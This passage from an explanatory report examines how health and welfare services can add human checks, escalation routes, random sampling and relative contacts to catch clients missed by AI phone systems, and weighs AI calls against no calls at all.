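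## Keeping a second route open

A second route helps only if it fails for different reasons from the AI system. If a nurse had phoned Frank on Wednesday and couldn't make out his slurred speech, the nurse could have asked him to repeat it, and he might have reached hospital two days before his heart attack. A second nurse reading Dawn's summary would have found only the same words, "feeling tired".

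### When two checks miss the same clients

In the earlier example of 1,000 clients, the AI system finds about 12 of the 20 people in trouble and misses about eight. Suppose someone also contacts every client separately and finds half of those in trouble. If that person is as likely to find the clients the system missed as the ones it found, they will find about four of the eight, and about four will still be missed.

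Cheaper checks can find only some of the eight, depending on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Clients missed | Could a second reader of the record find them? | Could someone who plays the recording find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client didn't mention the problem | 2.0 | No | Only from tone or background noise |
| The system misheard it | 1.8 | No | Yes |
| The record left it out | 1.6 | No | Yes |
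| The software raised no alert | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

Even a perfect second reader would find only about three clients, because the record contains nothing about the other five. Someone who played every call recording could find about six, if the service had kept the recordings. At five minutes a call, listening to them all would take 83 hours a week.

Leaving only four undetected is optimistic, because some clients hide their troubles from everyone. If four of the eight clients the AI system missed would also tell a human caller that they're fine, the caller might find two of the other four, leaving six undetected. The caller might still find ten of the 20 overall, but the system would already have found eight of those ten. So a service needs to know how many of the system's misses a second route finds, as well as its overall success rate.

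*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports how a Dutch eye clinic tested a Dutch version of Dora, the AI agent that phones patients after cataract surgery. Four weeks after their operations, 98 patients took a Dora call and then came in for an examination. The examinations found that four of them needed a change in care that the call hadn't flagged. Three had eye inflammation that caused no symptoms and was visible only under a microscope. The fourth had double vision, which staff traced to the eye that wasn't under review.

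A clinician who listened to the four-week calls found no symptom that Dora had missed. Listening had helped more in the first week, when two patients mentioned new specks in their vision and Dora missed this. When Dora asked again, both said no, and it recorded no specks. The study left out people with serious hearing or memory problems, and some of the researchers worked for Dora's maker.

Two human checks can also fail together. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) covers 5,140 doses of medicine that nurses gave under observation in a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them, but only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. The required checks had no clear effect on errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose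 to double-check, perhaps because they had noticed something odd.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, advises the second nurse to compare the dose with the original order before looking at a colleague's check. A welfare caller could similarly ask how the client is before opening the AI report, then use the report to raise anything the client hasn't mentioned.

Using a different AI model as the second reader may add less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15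 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. These results come from exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about reading welfare reports.

### Letting callers reach a person

A surgery with an AI receptionist can keep a list of phone numbers whose calls go straight to a person. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that this list was one of the most valuable things they had, but almost no patients knew about it. Some complaints to Healthwatch were about vulnerable people who were already on the list, but nobody had told them or their worried relatives.

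A patient can ask to join the list, or a relative can ask for them, though some surgeries take requests only by email or online form. Surgeries would do better to add people themselves, starting with anyone whose record mentions a speech, hearing or memory problem, and then ring to tell them. The list works by phone number, so a patient who rings from her daughter's house will still get the AI system. The main drawback is presumably the extra work for receptionists. Healthwatch gives no figures for that work, or for whether people on the list get help sooner.

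Other callers have to ask for a person. Surgeries can choose phrases that transfer a call immediately, such as a request for reception or "you asked me to ring back". They can also decide what happens when a caller has no smartphone or internet. Suppliers told Healthwatch that these callers wouldn't reach a person automatically, and most surgeries had never thought to check.

But the software has to recognise the request. The stroke patient in South Yorkshire could have asked for reception and still not got through. She might have managed to press a key, or the system could transfer anyone whose speech it has twice failed to recognise. Dora similarly asks a patient to repeat an unclear answer up to twice and, if it still lacks information, marks the call for a clinician to review. These reviews take up staff time. A week after surgery, Dora marked 51 of 87 patients for review, while clinicians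 who phoned the same patients had concerns about only one.

English surgeries must let patients telephone or visit in person, as the health minister Stephen Kinnock confirmed in *General Practitioners* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. But in a survey of more than 900 people by the charity Re-engage, about a third of those aged 75 or over had been forced to request an appointment online, as Tomlinson reported in *GPs found to have 'forced elderly to book appointments online'* (2026). A surgery where an AI system answers every call might argue that it meets the requirement because its patients can telephone.

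### Contact that the service starts

Many people won't ring even when a person would answer. CareLine, a telephone service for older people in Singapore, is staffed day and night. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences, perceptions and utilization of CareLine*, studied 9,512 users and found that about a fifth had never called in, while 64 people made 68.5% of the incoming calls. One user had at first thought of CareLine as an emergency number and didn't want to disturb anyone. Some of those who never called may have needed nothing, but the call log can't show which ones.

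So a service also needs to contact clients itself. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026) tested nurses' calls to high-risk patients two days after they left hospital in British Columbia. Patients assigned a call made 28% fewer emergency department visits over the next week than those who weren't, and 12% fewer over a month. Readmissions didn't change significantly. In 40% of completed calls, the nurse found a gap in the patient's follow-up care or understanding of the discharge instructions.

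This is good evidence that a nurse's call is better than no call, although who got one depended partly on staff availability. It doesn't show how much a nurse would add to an AI call. Calling 1,000 clients once a month for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, slightly more than one full-time job.

The nurses completed calls with only 1,752 of the 3,911 patients they were meant to reach. Urgent follow-up can also fail to reach people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, staff phoned or texted chatbot users whose answers suggested a risk of suicide. Only 31% responded in one phase of the study and 42% in the next.

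Human and AI callers will both miss clients who don't pick up the phone, so those clients need a visit. In Jeongeup, 11.2% of the people who had agreed to AI calls never answered one. At that rate, 112 out of 1,000 clients would need a visit, and seeing each of them once would take 112 hours if a visit took an hour with travel.

### How many clients to sample

Random phone calls can show whether clients are doing well when the AI system reports that they are. A staff member picks some of these clients at random, calls them and compares what they say with the AI record.

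Suppose a fault affects 2% of these clients. The chance that *n* randomly chosen clients include none of them is 0.98^n. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the service needs

0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

That means 149 completed contacts, which would take about 25 hours at ten minutes each, or two hours a week for three months. If the caller would recognise the fault only half the time, the service would need 299 contacts.

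If none of the 149 clients has the problem, the fault probably affects fewer than 2%, but it could still affect some. The calls also won't find many of the clients in trouble. In the example, 939 of the 1,000 clients raise no alert, and about eight of those are in trouble. A sample of 149 would include one or two of the eight on average, and a caller who spots half of them would find fewer than one. The service would use the calls mainly to decide whether to fix the system or contact everyone.

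A service that phones clients to check for faults in the AI system needs far fewer calls if it can guess whom a fault affects. Suppose a fault affects 20 clients, all among a group of 50 with impaired speech. Calling six people in that group at random would give a better than 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. A wider sample is still useful for finding faults that nobody suspected.

Unanswered calls make sampling harder. At the completion rate in British Columbia, staff would have to try more than 330 clients to complete 149 calls. *Early Post-discharge Telephone Follow-Up in a Psychiatric ED* warns that people who answer may differ from those who don't, for instance in how severe their symptoms are. If staff replace each client who doesn't answer with one who does, they could leave out the people the system fails. It would be better to visit a few of the clients who don't answer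 and report their results separately.

### A relative or advocate

A relative who visits can notice that someone's clothes have become loose, which a telephone call would not reveal. Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff in English hospitals can ring a helpline for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns. Staff must also ask patients and families at least once a day how the patient is.

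NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports 12,301 calls. About a third helped identify a deteriorating patient, and 524 led to potentially life-saving transfers to more intensive care. These figures are impressive for a second route, but without a comparison group we don't know how many of those patients staff would have transferred in time anyway.

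Only 32% of people in a public survey had heard of the scheme, and those with more education were four times as likely to know about it. An early evaluation also found barriers for people who are isolated or have cognitive impairments.

A welfare service could ask each client to name a contact, then ring that contact monthly to ask whether the client seems different. Clients should choose in private, in case they fear the relative they would be expected to name. Those with nobody to name would need an advocate, such as a volunteer who visits. This would cost the service little if relatives acted as contacts, and more if it had to recruit and train advocates. There seems to be no trial of using a named contact alongside an AI caller, so the effect is unknown.

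### Measuring silent failures

In NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony Data in General Practice, August 2026* (2026), 25.3% of 27.2 million calls ended in the automated menu and still counted as "dealt with". Some of these callers will have got what they needed from a recorded message. But NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony in General Practice*, which explains the data, says the figures can't show why people rang or how many different people did. Someone who gave up during the menu four times could therefore appear as four calls dealt with.

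A service with an AI system could learn more by measuring these things:

| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned calls | Where the caller hung up, and whether the same number rang again | Some callers hang up because they have their answer |
| Clients who left | How many left before and after the system arrived, and their reasons | People also leave because they move house |
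| Requests for a person | How often callers asked, and how many got through | Few requests may mean that callers don't know they can ask |
| Agreement with direct contact | What the AI record said and what the client told a person | A high overall figure can hide the failures that matter most |

The last of these needs particular care because, in the example, a system that reported that all 1,000 clients were well would be right 98% of the time and still miss all 20 who were in trouble. The service should separately count the clients who were well according to the system but whom a person found in trouble. The caller should also note when the contact took place, because a client who was fine on Tuesday may be ill by Thursday.

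### When the alternative is no call

A service with no staff to spare could object to these safeguards on the grounds that its only alternative to AI calls is no calls at all. If nobody phones the 1,000 clients, the service finds only those who ask for help or whom somebody else notices. An AI system that finds 12 of the 20 could be a great improvement, and requiring a perfect second route before the calls start might leave all 20 without help.

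Munjal Shah, who runs Hippocratic AI, argues in the NEJM AI podcast *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI* that AI voice agents can reach patients whom health systems now miss. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities* (2025) describes a week in 2024 when his company's system called 1,878 people in Pennsylvania and Maryland who were due for bowel cancer screening but had no online account. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% agreed to receive a testing kit, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. In total, 191 people agreed who might otherwise have heard nothing. The study didn't track whether they used the kits, and it didn't compare the system with human callers.

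Randomised trials offer some support. In *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, 86.4% of patients in a programme with AI calls came to follow-up appointments, compared with 72.6% of the others. The calls may not explain the whole difference, because the programme also used questionnaires and fewer than half of its attempted AI calls connected. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, found no significant difference in quality of life between patients who got AI calls and those who got usual care, but the trial recruited only 103 of the 385 people it needed.

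An AI system may also be better than a relative who interprets. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that patients could hear safety advice in their own language, while the doctor could get a fuller account in English. This argument depends on how well the software handles the language, and it is weaker if the surgery could book a professional interpreter by telephone.

Comparing AI calls with no calls is fair when the clients had no calls before and the service keeps any other contact they have. Someone must also be able to act on what the system finds. Even then, AI calls won't suit every purpose. Shah himself describes a hospice project in which the technology didn't give families the emotional support they needed.

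The comparison is less fair when the service has chosen not to pay for staff. According to Healthwatch, South Yorkshire surgeries struggled to recruit receptionists, who would have earned the minimum wage or little more. Yet one surgery told its patients in writing that its AI system cost more than a receptionist, so better pay might have attracted someone.

The AI system can answer every caller at once, which an extra receptionist cannot do. The surgery should compare the system with what the same money would buy, including better pay for its existing staff. If it still prefers the system, it can tell patients that this was a choice, though sometimes whoever sets the surgery's budget is really the one choosing.

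A service can also make AI calls the only alternative to no calls by letting its human callers go. In Trivedi's trial, another company bought the supplier and the AI calls stopped. The researchers couldn't find a replacement and sent the remaining questions by text and email. NHS North East London tells practices to agree in advance what will happen if an AI receptionist fails, but a plan to return to human calls needs people who can make them. A council that dropped its callers five years ago could truthfully say that nobody else would ring its clients now, but it should compare its AI system with the calls those people used to make.
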